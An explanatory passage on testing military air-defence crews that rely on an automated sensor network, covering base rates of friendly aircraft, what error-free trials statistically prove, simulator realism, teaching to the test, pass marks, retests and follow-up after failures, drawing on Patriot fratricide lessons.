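How cautious a crew should be depends partly on how many friendly aircraft are flying. In 2003 there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a crew that called 2 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile would misjudge at least 80 for each missile. In a test with ten threats and ten friendly aircraft, the same crew would usually make no such mistake and would look safe.

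In the silently wrong condition, evaluators should score the falsely labelled aircraft separately. If three labels in 30 are false and the crew believes every label, it will score 90% overall despite misidentifying all three of those aircraft.

These percentages are rough when a test contains few contacts. A crew that recognises eight of ten threats scores 80 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of a real crew.

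### What a clean record can prove

Wrongful engagements are rare, so a short test gives little evidence of how often they will happen. Suppose a crew faces a friendly aircraft in each of 60 independent trials and never fires at one. If its true error rate were 5 per cent, it would have about a 4.6 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of making no errors. Statisticians conventionally rule out a rate that would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time. The clean record therefore makes a rate above about 5 per cent unlikely, but a crew with a 3 per cent rate would still have a 16 per cent chance of the same result.

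A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.

| Independent trials without an error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures apply only if the crew makes no errors. If it fires wrongly once, it needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to show an error rate below 1 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty airliners in one simulated battle can't be counted as 60 trials, because a crew that believes an air raid has begun may misjudge all of them for the same reason. If each trial needs a separate 20-minute scenario, 300 trials take 100 hours. Twelve crews could share them, at 25 trials and a little over eight hours each, but the result would then be an average across crews. An average error rate of 1 per cent could mean that every crew fires wrongly once in 100 trials, or that one crew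 does so 12 times in 100 and the others never do.

Evaluators can learn more from errors that happen often enough to count. They can record how often a crew accepts a false label, calls a friendly aircraft hostile and then corrects itself, or prepares a shot that somebody stops. The Gettysburg, for instance, targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing at it. Evaluators can't convert these counts into a rate of wrongful fire, but the counts show how often a crew depends on its last safeguard.

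### How realistic the simulator has to be

In a simulator, realistic clues to an error matter more than a realistic cabin. If a false track always jumps sideways before its label changes, crews will learn to look for the jump, which the real mesh may never produce. Test writers could replay recorded output from the real mesh, including its errors, and add the radio traffic and interruptions of a busy night.

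Any simulation leaves something out. The simulation used for DASH could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays manually. That may be good enough for planning an air strike, but a mesh crew needs to see how haze changes what each sensor reports. Hawley argues that perhaps the most serious problem with simulators is the difficulty of training for extreme situations, because that is when people most need to step in.

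A unit can check its simulator by repeating a few trials outdoors, using real aircraft as friends and threats and weapons that cannot fire. If crews that do well in the simulator do badly outdoors, their simulator scores are a weaker guide to real performance than they seem. A software update can change the mesh's errors, so results from before the update may no longer apply.

### Teaching to the test and pressure to pass

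A test loses its value when instructors know what is in it. They may drill crews on those cases without meaning to cheat, particularly if commanders judge instructors by how many crews pass. According to Hawley, rote drills became the measure of readiness in Patriot units in much the same way. Keeping the test writers separate from the instructors and retiring each scenario after one round of testing would help.

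Hawley's team faced "enormous pressure" to approve the Patriot software it was testing, on the promise that somebody would fix its problems later. Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored the weaknesses in the operators' performance and training, although similar weaknesses had contributed to the shootdowns. A battalion commander who needs crews certified by a deadline has much the same reason to overlook a bad score.

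Evaluators are more credible if they do not work for the crew's commander and if they report every run, including those that failed for technical reasons. They should also set the scenarios and pass marks in advance. If planners simplify a battle because a crew is struggling, the evaluators can record the crew's performance up to that point as its result and treat the rest as training.

### Setting a pass mark

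Each service has to choose its own pass mark. A fair standard needs a minimum for threats recognised and a maximum for friendly aircraft called hostile, and crews should have to meet both in each of the three conditions. If evaluators averaged scores across the conditions, a crew could do dangerously badly when the mesh was wrong without warning and still pass by doing almost perfectly when it worked.

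The number of threats in the test matters as much as the pass mark. Suppose a crew must recognise at least eight of ten threats to pass. A crew that recognises 80 per cent of threats on average would fail about a third of the time through bad luck, and one that recognises 60 per cent would pass about one time in six. With 40 threats and a pass mark of 32, the weaker crew would pass less than one time in 100. The better crew would still fail about four times in ten, so the unit should set the pass mark somewhat below the level it wants crews to reach.

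Retests add to the problem. If the weaker crew took the ten-threat test three times without learning anything in between, its chance of passing at least once would rise from 17 to 42 per cent. A retest should therefore follow further training, use new scenarios and preferably contain more contacts than the first test.

### After a failed test

The unit can use the pattern of scores to decide what to do next. A crew that does badly even with a working mesh probably needs basic training. A crew that fails only when the mesh goes down lacks manual skills or cannot divide up the work. A crew that fails only when the mesh is silently wrong may not be checking, or may be checking but missing the contradiction. The recordings can help show which. If nearly every crew accepts the same false label, the unit should suspect the display or the procedures before blaming the crews.

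A crew that fails could serve under restrictions, such as needing approval from a higher headquarters for every shot when the mesh is down, until it passes a retest. This protects friendly aircraft only while the radio link works, and getting approval may take too long against a fast missile. A commander who is short of crews may still prefer a restricted crew to none, but should know that the restriction lowers the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft and may raise the risk of letting a missile through.

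Somebody also has to be responsible for fixing the weaknesses a test finds. In the Patriot test, the Army's rules required equipment managers to produce a "get well" plan for any fault, and the independent evaluator monitored their progress. The evaluator could also report a training weakness to the responsible commands, but it judged that it had no power to make them acknowledge the problem or plan a remedy. Hawley found that Patriot's developers had often labelled human errors in earlier tests as training issues to fix later, and that in most cases nobody fixed them. A mesh unit could avoid this by giving each failed condition a named officer, a deadline and a retest date.
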